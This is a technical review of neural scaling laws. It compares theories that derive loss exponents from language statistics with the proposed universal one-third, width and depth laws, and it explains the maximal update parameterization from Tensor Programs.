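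*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) also tests how well trees describe real text. It uses "tree-grams", models that combine neighboring tokens two at a time and learn the hidden features from the data. On simple children's stories, tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as the best available estimate of what is possible, for contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, they did worse than deep transformers. Das and colleagues caution that poor optimization may explain this, so it isn't clear whether trees are the wrong description of long passages or just hard to train.

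In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues identify two more limits of the earlier work on toy grammars. That work did not link the statistics of real language to scaling exponents, and its tests on text used single characters and very short contexts. They therefore drop the artificial grammar and keep the counting argument, using correlations measured directly in text.

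## Deriving scaling exponents from the data

Cagnetta and colleagues set out to predict the exponents of neural scaling laws, the power laws that describe how a network's loss falls as the training set, the network or the computing budget grows. Companies use these laws to plan large training runs, but they get the exponents by fitting curves to smaller runs. Deriving the exponents from the data would explain why they have the values they do and show whether a better architecture could change them.

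### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves for six networks in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples. Earlier theory had typically predicted an exponent of 0.5, at which four times as much data halves the error. The measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, according to a summary republished by ETF Trends. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve but left the exponent unchanged, much as Merrill and colleagues later found for transformers and hybrids.

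In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of transformer language models follows power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, doubling the model's size halves the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any additional computation to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the data should grow about as fast as the model. Merrill and colleagues fitted a law of the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

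Part of this disagreement came from how parameters were counted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, could reproduce it by including or leaving out the embedding parameters, which assign a vector to each token in the vocabulary.

### Why theorists aim at the exponent

In a law of the form $L = c/P^{\alpha} + E$, where $P$ is the size of the training set, the coefficient $c$ depends on many details, such as the unit used to count the data. If a text has 1.3 tokens per word and $\alpha$ is 0.2, counting words instead of tokens lowers $c$ by 5% but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. The exponent also matters more than $c$ in the long run. When the data grow a millionfold, the reducible loss, $L - E$, falls 8-fold with an exponent of 0.15 and 16-fold with an exponent of 0.20.

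Physicists can often calculate exponents for systems whose other properties are too complicated to derive. Simon and colleagues list neural scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler and Hooke as simple regularities in coarse quantities. Kepler found his laws by fitting observations, and Newton derived them from more basic laws decades later.

### Adding up what the network has not learned

The simplest derivation treats a task as a sum of independent features, numbered from the most important to the least. Suppose feature $k$ accounts for a share of the target's variance proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. With $P$ examples, a learner has $P$ equations, enough to determine about $P$ unknown weights. If it gets the first $P$ features right and knows nothing about the others, its remaining error is proportional to

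$$\sum_{k>P}k^{-(1+a)}\approx\int_P^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk=\frac{P^{-a}}{a}$$

The power law in the data directly produces the power law in the error. For $a=0.5$, 100 examples leave about 8% of the variance unexplained and 10,000 leave 0.8%.

The derivation assumes that the learner picks up the largest features first. Linear networks do, because gradient descent reduces the error in each feature at a rate proportional to its variance. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), an online essay, hypothesizes that ordinary nonlinear networks learn in almost the same way.

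Theories of kernel regression make the argument rigorous. In these theories, the kernel determines the features and the order in which the learner picks them up, so the exponent depends on how the target's variance is spread over those features. The neural tangent kernel depends on the architecture, so two very wide networks with different architectures could have different exponents on the same data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can also depend on whether a network learns features and on how researchers preprocess the data.

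### Manifolds and quanta

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues derive the scaling exponent from the distance between neighboring examples, which shrinks as $P^{-1/d}$ for $P$ examples on a $d$-dimensional surface. If a network interpolates between the examples, its error shrinks as some power $s$ of this distance, so the exponent is $s/d$. Smoother targets have a larger $s$. With $s=4$ and $d=50$, the exponent is 0.08.

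We can also get this result from the sum above by treating the target as a mixture of waves on the surface. The number of waves with a frequency below $\omega$ grows as $\omega^d$. If a wave's variance falls as $\omega^{-(d+s)}$, then the $k$-th wave has a variance proportional to $k^{-(1+s/d)}$, so $a=s/d$. Bahri and colleagues distinguish this case from a variance-limited one, in which only sampling noise remains and the error falls as $1/P$, whatever the dimension of the data.

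Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that what a language model learns comes in discrete units, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. Suppose the $k$-th most common quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. A model with room for $n$ quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to $n^{-a}$, by the same sum as before.

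With limited data, the calculation changes. If a model has to see a quantum $m$ times to learn it, it learns only those up to about $k=(P/m)^{1/(1+a)}$, because rarer ones do not appear often enough. The reducible loss is then proportional to

$$P^{-a/(1+a)}$$

For $a=0.5$ the exponent is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the simplest derivation. The number $m$ affects only the coefficient.

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove versions of these results for any task that breaks down into independent patterns with such frequencies. They assume that the number of patterns a model can hold grows as a power of its parameter count, and that this power depends on the architecture. In their theory, a better architecture can therefore improve the exponent for model size but not the one for data.

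The manifold and quantum theories may suit different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models data with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. In one regime of the model, the data form many separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, and in the other, a single manifold dominates.

### Do tokens fall one at a time?

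If quanta exist, a smooth loss curve should be the sum of many sudden improvements. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these improvements in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation text. Typically, a token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a fairly short interval and leveled off again. The drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

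The number of tokens whose loss dropped at a given time declined over training, roughly as a power law. Wang and colleagues reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve by adding up drops of one standard shape at the measured times. They also made the validation loss fall 11% faster by changing the training data to favor samples with tokens that models tend to learn in a chosen part of training.

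These results fit the quantum theory well, but they come from the training runs whose loss they explain, so they don't predict an exponent in advance. A drop in one token's loss also doesn't show which quantum, if any, caused it.

Predicting an exponent requires a statistic that can be measured without training the network, such as token frequency. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) uses token frequencies to calculate how a simple model's loss depends on width, and experiments on natural text support the result. But that model has fixed random representations and uses only one previous token, whereas language models learn their representations and can use thousands.

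### How far back a network can usefully look

Cagnetta and colleagues build their theory on two statistics that describe how the past of a text bears on its next token. One is the conditional entropy $H_n$, the loss of a perfect predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens. It falls as $n$ grows, and they assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other is the correlation between tokens at a distance $n$. For each pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, let

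$$C_{\mu\nu}(n)=\Pr(\mu,\text{ then }\nu\text{ at distance }n)-\Pr(\mu)\Pr(\nu)$$

This is zero if the two are unrelated. The largest singular value of the whole matrix measures its strongest pattern, and they find that this value falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

A network can only learn from a correlation that it can distinguish from chance. Suppose two tokens each make up 1% of a text. If they were unrelated, they would occur 20 places apart at 0.01% of positions, but the true figure is 0.02%, so the correlation is 0.0001. In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance shifts the observed frequency by about $\sqrt{0.0002/P}$, which is also 0.0001 when $P=20{,}000$. In a much smaller sample, the chance variation is larger than the correlation and hides it.

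The noise always shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$, so the strongest correlation at distance $n$ becomes visible when $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds a multiple of $P^{-1/2}$. This sets a horizon, the greatest distance from which the network can learn anything:

$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The same comparison of signal and noise gave the number of examples needed in the random hierarchy model.

Now suppose that the network makes good use of everything within the horizon and no use of anything beyond it. Its loss is then close to $H_{n^*}$, and

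$$L(P)-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

The formula contains no property of the network and no number that has to be fitted to its learning curve.

### Measurements on two corpora

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

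| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\alpha=\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured $\alpha$ (95% interval, first eight points) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should therefore extend the horizon 3.7-fold and reduce the reducible loss by about 35%.

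The researchers could measure correlations directly from the text, but not entropies. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million pairs and 550 billion triples, far more than any of these texts contain. They therefore estimated the entropies by training models on more and more text and tracking the loss at each context length as it approached a limit. For WikiText, the loss had clearly settled at only the first three context lengths, so the value of 0.265 comes from a line through three points. The WikiText correlations also fall in two stages. The researchers used only the first, up to a distance of about 32 tokens, because the horizon stays within that range at these data sizes.

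For the learning curves, Cagnetta and colleagues trained and tuned a separate model at each dataset size, checking that a larger one would do no better. The measured exponents agree with the predictions, but on TinyStories they decrease as the fit includes larger datasets. Fitting all twelve points gives an interval of 0.149 to 0.175, which only just overlaps the predicted range. They expect such a departure once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

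A more detailed test uses the $n$-gram loss $L_n(P)$, a network's loss when it sees exactly $n$ previous tokens. The theory predicts that these curves all have the same shape:

$$L_n(P)= n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(\frac{P}{n^{2\beta}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a single function for every $n$. On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 16 tokens should look like the curve for 4 tokens with 11.5 times as much data at each point and 0.64 times the loss. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves in this way, they fell on top of one another for both corpora. Values of $\beta$ outside the measured range made the match visibly worse.

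The exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best for $\beta$ around 0.65. With that value, the formula gives $\alpha=0.25$, but the model's learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore imply different values of $\beta$ for this model, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

### Which architectures the evidence covers

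All the learning curves come from transformers. These are GPT-2-style models with two ways of encoding position, plus LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained the state-space model Mamba on TinyStories, but only to check the entropy curve, and it approached the same limit as the transformers. Das and colleagues report the same convergence for GPT-2, Llama and Mamba models with contexts of up to 32 tokens. This is good evidence that $\gamma$ is a property of the text, but we don't yet know whether Mamba's loss falls with the predicted exponent.

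The answer depends on how fast a network learns within its horizon. If the error from making poor use of visible tokens falls as $P^{-\delta}$, the full theory gives

$$\alpha=\min\left(\delta,\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\right)$$

For a slow learner, the exponent is the smaller value $\delta$, which depends on the architecture. To check which case applies, Cagnetta and colleagues examined a GPT-2-style model at context lengths of up to 12 tokens, using at least ten times as much data as those contexts require. The remaining error fell faster than $P^{-0.185}$ at every context length.

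Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and simple counting models to learn slowly, because the number of possible contexts grows so quickly with their length. They suggest that state-space models and perhaps even convolutional networks might share the transformers' exponent and differ only in the coefficient. An architecture could also do better than the formula predicts, as convolutional networks did on the toy language in the last section, though Cagnetta and colleagues say this may not carry over to natural language.

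In slides for a talk about the theory, Nakaishi (2026) calls it a considerable success but points out that its two main ingredients remain unexplained. Nobody has explained why transformers learn so quickly once a correlation becomes visible, or why the statistics of language follow power laws.

The horizons in these experiments were also only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. If the TinyStories exponents held at every distance, extending a horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues say they ran their experiments at an academic scale and that the theory still needs testing at an industrial scale.

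### The irreducible loss

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues leave it out when they fit both $\gamma$ and the learning curves. Suppose the true entropy were $H_n=1+3n^{-1/2}$. Near $n=4$, a log-log fit would give an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The learning curve would look flatter by the same factor, because the loss at each dataset size is the entropy at the horizon. The relation between the two exponents could therefore pass the test even if neither exponent described the reducible loss.

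Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the loss falls each time the context doubles. The irreducible loss cancels out of the difference $H_n-H_{2n}$, which should still fall as $n^{-\gamma}$. They tested two Llama models and two hybrid Qwen models on 500 long documents from a collection of books and 500 from a collection of scientific papers. In both collections, the difference followed a power law over three orders of magnitude of context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. A second method gave values about 0.06 higher. These results are close to those of Cagnetta and colleagues, although the texts differ, and they extend the assumption about entropy to contexts far longer than a few sentences.

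### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues also challenge the idea that scaling laws must come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. At each step the walker follows a random available link, so the data contain no power laws, and correlations decay exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 0.75 for data.

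The result refutes the general claim but is consistent with the language-statistics theory. In a random walk, only the current position helps to predict the next one, so looking further back doesn't change $H_n$. All the reducible loss comes from poor use of a token that is already within the horizon, which is the case where $\delta$ sets the exponent. Counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1, so the transformers learned more slowly than this simple method would.

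Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained two-layer transformers on web text, and then on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, down to one in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout. If long-range structure set this exponent, removing the structure should have changed it. But the two groups' experiments aren't directly comparable. Barkeshli and colleagues kept the model size fixed along each curve, trained on each token once and included the irreducible loss in their fits, while Cagnetta and colleagues used models large enough that size didn't matter and trained them for many passes. Liu and Gore, whose proposal comes next, would also expect exponents not to depend on the data.

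No one seems to have independently replicated $\alpha=\gamma/(2\beta)$ on a third corpus. Computer code would be a good choice. Lufkin and colleagues found that in code, the gain from doubling the context stays flat up to about a kilobyte and only then declines, while in formal proofs written in Lean it peaks at a few hundred bytes, so no single $\gamma$ describes either of them. If the loss follows the entropy at the horizon, the learning curve of a transformer trained on code should bend where the entropy curve does, instead of being a straight power law.

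## Scaling exponents proposed to be the same for all data

Liu and Gore would expect a transformer trained on code to have the same exponent as one trained on children's stories. In June 2026 they proposed that three terms make up the reducible loss of current language models:

$$L-L_0=c_1\,\tau^{-1/3}+c_2\,m^{-1}+c_3\,\ell^{-1}$$

Here $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, $m$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $\tau$ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Under this hypothesis, changes to the data or the design affect the coefficients but not the exponents. Most large models see each token only once, so $\tau$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens $D$, and the first term becomes proportional to $D^{-1/3}$.

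With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla models, a 13-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096, 64 layers and a trillion training tokens has a loss of

$$0.108+0.093+0.047+1.785\approx 2.03$$

Eight times as much data would lower this by 0.054, and twice as many layers by 0.023.

Each of the three exponents comes from a separate mechanism, described in an earlier paper that Liu and Gore wrote with others.

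### Training time: softmax and close calls

Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of the better one depends on the gap $g$ between their scores:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If the better candidate is the correct one, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of $1-p$. This strength is 0.12 for a gap of 2, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8, so the push weakens as the predictions become more confident.

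Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer network that learns to imitate another one with very confident outputs. The network soon gets the relative sizes of the scores right, and after that it mainly has to make them larger. Let $\beta$ be the overall size of the scores, so that a case with a relative gap $\Delta$ has an actual gap of $\beta\Delta$. The loss on that case is nearly zero unless $\Delta$ is smaller than about $1/\beta$. If the data contain close calls of every degree, the share of cases with such a small gap is proportional to $1/\beta$. The loss and its gradient are then

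$$L\approx\frac{c}{\beta},\qquad -\frac{dL}{d\beta}\approx\frac{c}{\beta^2}$$

Gradient descent increases $\beta$ at a rate proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so $\beta$ grows as $\tau^{1/3}$ and the loss falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$. Halving the loss requires doubling $\beta$, which takes eight times as long. The frequencies of words or skills affect only the constant $c$.

In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), a separate group, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, derived the same exponent for a classifier with definite labels. They included the noise from training on small batches and found that, at a constant learning rate, the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of 1/3.

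The derivation works only while $\beta$ is large but well below the value needed to match the target. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for scores that follow a bell curve, "large" means above about 4.55 and that language requires a value of at least 6.87. If the true value is close to this minimum, the derivation applies only over a narrow range. In the Pythia models, the size of the output scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped, while the loss kept falling with an exponent near 1/3. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover.

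A follow-up paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), suggests another possible cause, the softmax that attention uses to decide how much to draw from each earlier token. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's raw scores, which removes the output softmax from the training objective. The output scores stopped growing, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as $\tau^{1/3}$. The later part of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3, so the output softmax can't be the only cause.

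### Width: more features than dimensions

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. It can't give each its own perpendicular direction, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The squared overlap of two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$. When one feature is active, the others therefore appear slightly active too, and doubling the width $m$ halves the resulting squared error.

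Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on a small network that compresses a list of features into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it. The $k$-th most common feature appeared with a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$. When they suppressed superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and for $a>1$ the exponent for width was about $a-1$. With strong superposition, they found

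$$\text{exponent}\approx\max\{1,\;2(a-1)\}$$

For $a=1.2$, superposition therefore raises the exponent from 0.2 to 1. The exponent stays at 1 for any $a$ up to 1.5, but for more skewed frequencies it depends on the data again. Token frequencies in language have $a$ close to 1. The rule comes from experiments, and Liu and colleagues haven't derived where the change occurs.

In four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of width.

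### Depth: layers that average their errors

If the $\ell$ layers that add to a transformer's residual stream all estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as $1/\ell$. Layers could also act as small steps along a smooth path. When they did so in the small residual networks that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) trained for *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, the error fell as $1/\ell^3$, so doubling the depth cut it to an eighth instead of a half.

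To see which description fits language models, the researchers measured how far each layer turns the residual stream vector. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers all turned it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the angles shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, unlike steps along a smooth path.

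The exponent alone would not have been enough to establish the averaging account, because small networks that were learning a smooth path also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it rose to 3 only later. If the averaging account is right, language models use their depth inefficiently, and an architecture whose layers built more on the outputs of earlier layers might not be limited by the $1/\ell$ law.

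### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore mostly fitted the coefficients with the exponents fixed at their predicted values, but they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Loss as a function of | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Training tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
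| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Training tokens | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

Farseer is another set of models trained to study scaling. The prediction for parameters follows from the other two, because a model of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If width and depth grow together, the parameter count grows as $m^3$, so a loss proportional to $1/m$ is inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count. Splitting extra computation evenly between parameters and data then gives an exponent of 1/6 for computation, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation.

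Liu and Gore say that the evidence from Pythia is weaker for width and depth than for time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. They fitted three coefficients to the final losses of just six models. Farseer can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, because the two always grow in proportion in its models.

Their choice of data is another weakness. They dropped 10 of the 245 Chinchilla results and 80 of the 404 Farseer results as undertrained. They chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed the predicted exponents, which may have pulled the free fits toward those values. Other analyses of the Chinchilla data give somewhat different exponents for training tokens. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues obtained 0.30 ± 0.01 from about 200 of the results. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained 0.37 from a single formula for all models,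 and an average of 0.41 from fitting each model size separately. One third lies within this range, but the data don't determine the exponent as precisely as the quoted errors suggest.

### General about data, specific about architecture

Within limits, the hypothesis applies regardless of the data, but it relies on softmax and on layers that add to a residual stream. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without softmax. The models were given numerically labeled examples and had to predict the average label of the two most similar to a new input. The researchers varied how unevenly the inputs were spread over different directions.

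With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$ for every kind of data tested. With linear attention, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier task, where the model only had to find the closest example, linear attention kept improving with depth, but the exponent depended on the data. A single softmax layer solved that task completely.

The main softmax model is built to output an average of its layers' predictions, so the experiment is stronger evidence about what averaging can do than about whether ordinary transformers average. Simulations closer to a standard transformer gave similar signs of a $1/\ell$ law.

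These results matter for hybrids, in which most layers may use a form of linear attention. Hybrids still have a softmax at the output, so the one-third law could hold for them even if the depth law did not. Merrill and colleagues found similar data exponents for transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, which would fit a shared mechanism, but the exponents were about 0.22 instead of 0.33.

By contrast, the exponent in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory depends on the text, but it should be the same for any network that learns quickly enough from the context it can use.

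A data-independent exponent need not be one third. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a training-time exponent of about 1, whatever the data, in a simple network with superposition. Liu and Gore cite this as preliminary evidence for other universality classes.

### What the random walks show

Liu and Gore also cite the random-walk experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues, in which the loss followed a power law although the data contained no power laws. For the loss as a function of the amount of data, the best power-law fit had an error at least 50 times smaller than the best exponential fit.

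The exponents, however, changed with the data. For two-layer transformers trained with similar settings, the exponent for the number of parameters was about 1.0 on random walks and 0.5 on web text. The exponent for the amount of data was 0.75 on random walks and 0.41 on web text. This is evidence against the claim that data affect only the coefficients.

Random walks may fall outside the proposed class. The derivation of the one-third exponent assumes a continuous range of inputs with close calls of every degree, whereas a walker on this network can only be at one of about 8,000 points. But web text should belong to the class, and its exponent was also above one third.

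### Two predictions for language

For language, the two theories differ enough to matter in practice. Cagnetta and colleagues derived an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data. At an exponent of one third, it takes 8 times as much.

Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right, in different phases of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax is nearly linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. This is plausible for a single long training run, but it doesn't explain the TinyStories result very well, because each point on that learning curve is a fully trained model rather than an early stage of a longer run.

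Part of the disagreement may come from the irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues leave it out of their fits, which Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also object to. If 55% of the loss were reducible, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.18 in such a fit over a short range.

The two kinds of exponent can also coexist in one network. Kühn and colleagues analyzed a model with many separate sub-tasks, the $k$-th of which appears with a frequency proportional to $k^{-\nu}$. The error on each sub-task eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3, but the total error falls with an exponent of

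$$\min\left\{\tfrac13,\;1-\tfrac1\nu\right\}$$

For $\nu=1.2$ the exponent is 0.17, because the network keeps encountering rare sub-tasks for the first time. The second value in the formula equals the exponent that the quantum theory gives for limited data.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could generate two artificial languages whose statistics predict very different exponents, say 0.15 and 0.50, and train the same transformer on each, using every token once. They would know the irreducible loss exactly, so errors in estimating it could not distort the fits. If softmax alone sets the exponent, both loss curves should have an exponent near 0.33. If the statistics alone set it, the exponents should be 0.15 and 0.50. If both limit learning, the slower process should set the exponent for each language, giving 0.15 and 0.33.

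The researchers could then stop supplying new text and train for more passes over the same text. Liu and Gore argue that pre-training is limited by the number of steps, so the loss on unseen text should keep falling for some time. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the network can't detect more distant correlations without more data, so the improvement should soon stop.

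## Tensor Programs and the maximal update parameterization

Liu and Gore's formula takes the learning rate as given, but the best rate changes with the width of the network. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR10 at widths from 256 to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one or made its training diverge.

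Trying ten learning rates to find a good one is practical for a small model but usually too expensive for a very large one. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initialization and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning at a stable rate as width grows. Under these rules, the best settings for a small network should be close to the best for a large one.

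### Tensor Programs

μP came out of a theory of infinitely wide networks that Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, developed in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. The idea is to write everything a network does, including its training, as a list of steps that use only a few permitted operations on vectors of length $n$, the width:

- multiplying a vector by a random matrix, or by its transpose, where the entries of the matrix are independent with variance $1/n$
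- applying a fixed function to one or more vectors, coordinate by coordinate
- averaging the coordinates of a vector to get a single number

Yang proved that if the list stays fixed while $n$ goes to infinity, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, and each average approaches a fixed number. We can calculate these distributions and limits step by step without running the network.

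Suppose the coordinates of the input have a mean square of 1. After multiplication by a random matrix, each coordinate follows a bell curve with variance 1, by the central limit theorem. ReLU then halves the mean square at each layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. This is why a common initialization for ReLU networks doubles the variance of the weights.

Training fits into the same list because a gradient step makes a simple change to the matrix. If a layer's input was $x$ and the gradient at its output was $g$, the updated matrix acts on a later input $z$ as

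$$(W-\eta\,g x^{\top})z = Wz-\eta\,(x\cdot z)\,g$$

The first term is a multiplication by the original random matrix, and $x\cdot z$ is $n$ times an average. (The full calculation must also account for the fact that $x$, $z$ and $g$ depend on $W$.) More training therefore only makes the list longer. Recurrent networks also fit, although they use the same matrix at every position.

Some ways of scaling the weights and learning rates with $n$ lead to the kernel regime, and others make the outputs blow up. In 2021 Yang and Edward Hu identified the scaling that lets every layer's features change as much as possible without blowing up, and named it μP.

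### Why the learning rate should fall as 1/n

Most language models use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Each weight therefore moves by about $\eta$ per step, whether its gradient is large or small. A hidden unit computes $h=\sum_j w_jx_j$ over $n$ inputs. Suppose that lowering $h$ would reduce the loss. Adam then lowers $w_j$ where $x_j$ is positive and raises it where $x_j$ is negative. Either way, the product $w_jx_j$ falls by $\eta|x_j|$, so the changes add up instead of canceling:

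$$|\Delta h|\approx\eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|=\eta\,n\,\overline{|x|}$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of an input. To keep this change the same at every width, $\eta$ has to fall as $1/n$. An embedding layer contains no such sum. It looks up the vector for a token, and each number in that vector moves by about $\eta$ at any width, so its learning rate should stay fixed.

At a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes $h$ by about $0.001\times256\times0.8=0.2$, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Before training, $h$ has a typical size of 1, because the initial weights have random signs and their contributions mostly cancel. At a width of 2,048, the same learning rate would change $h$ by 1.6, more than its initial size. Dividing the rate by 8, to 0.000125, brings the change back to 0.2.

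The full rules for Adam, going from 256 to 2,048, are:

| Part of the network | Learning rate | Typical size of initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 8 | Divided by 2.8 |
| Output layer | Divided by 8 | Divided by 8 |
| Biases and normalization | Unchanged | Unchanged |

μP also changes attention. A transformer compares two vectors of length $d$, a query and a key, by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The usual design divides this sum by $\sqrt d$, which is right for unrelated vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so μP divides by $d$.

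Lowering the learning rate equally across the whole network would not be enough, because at an eighth of the original rate, the hidden layers would behave as before but the embeddings would learn eight times more slowly. Yang and colleagues found that, at a width of 8,192, a transformer trained with μP reached a lower loss than a standard one, even after they had tuned the standard one's learning rate.

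If a network has a well-defined infinite-width limit, its curve of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve as the network widens, so the best learning rate stops changing. This argument treats finite networks as approximations to an infinite one, in the spirit of the Discretization Hypothesis. But Yang and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't explain why the best learning rate settles at a small width while the loss keeps improving with width. If the loss settled that early too, there would be no reason to train the large model. Nobody has explained in general why the learning rate settles first. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer, which covers only linear networks.

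### The first large tests

Yang and colleagues tuned small proxies for two well-known language models and copied the settings to the full-sized versions. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, which took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

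For the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the proxy had a width of 256 instead of 4,096 and was 168 times smaller. Tuning it took 7% as much compute as training the full model. The full model then did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the researchers retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings as a baseline, its validation loss was 2.03, compared with 1.98 with μP.

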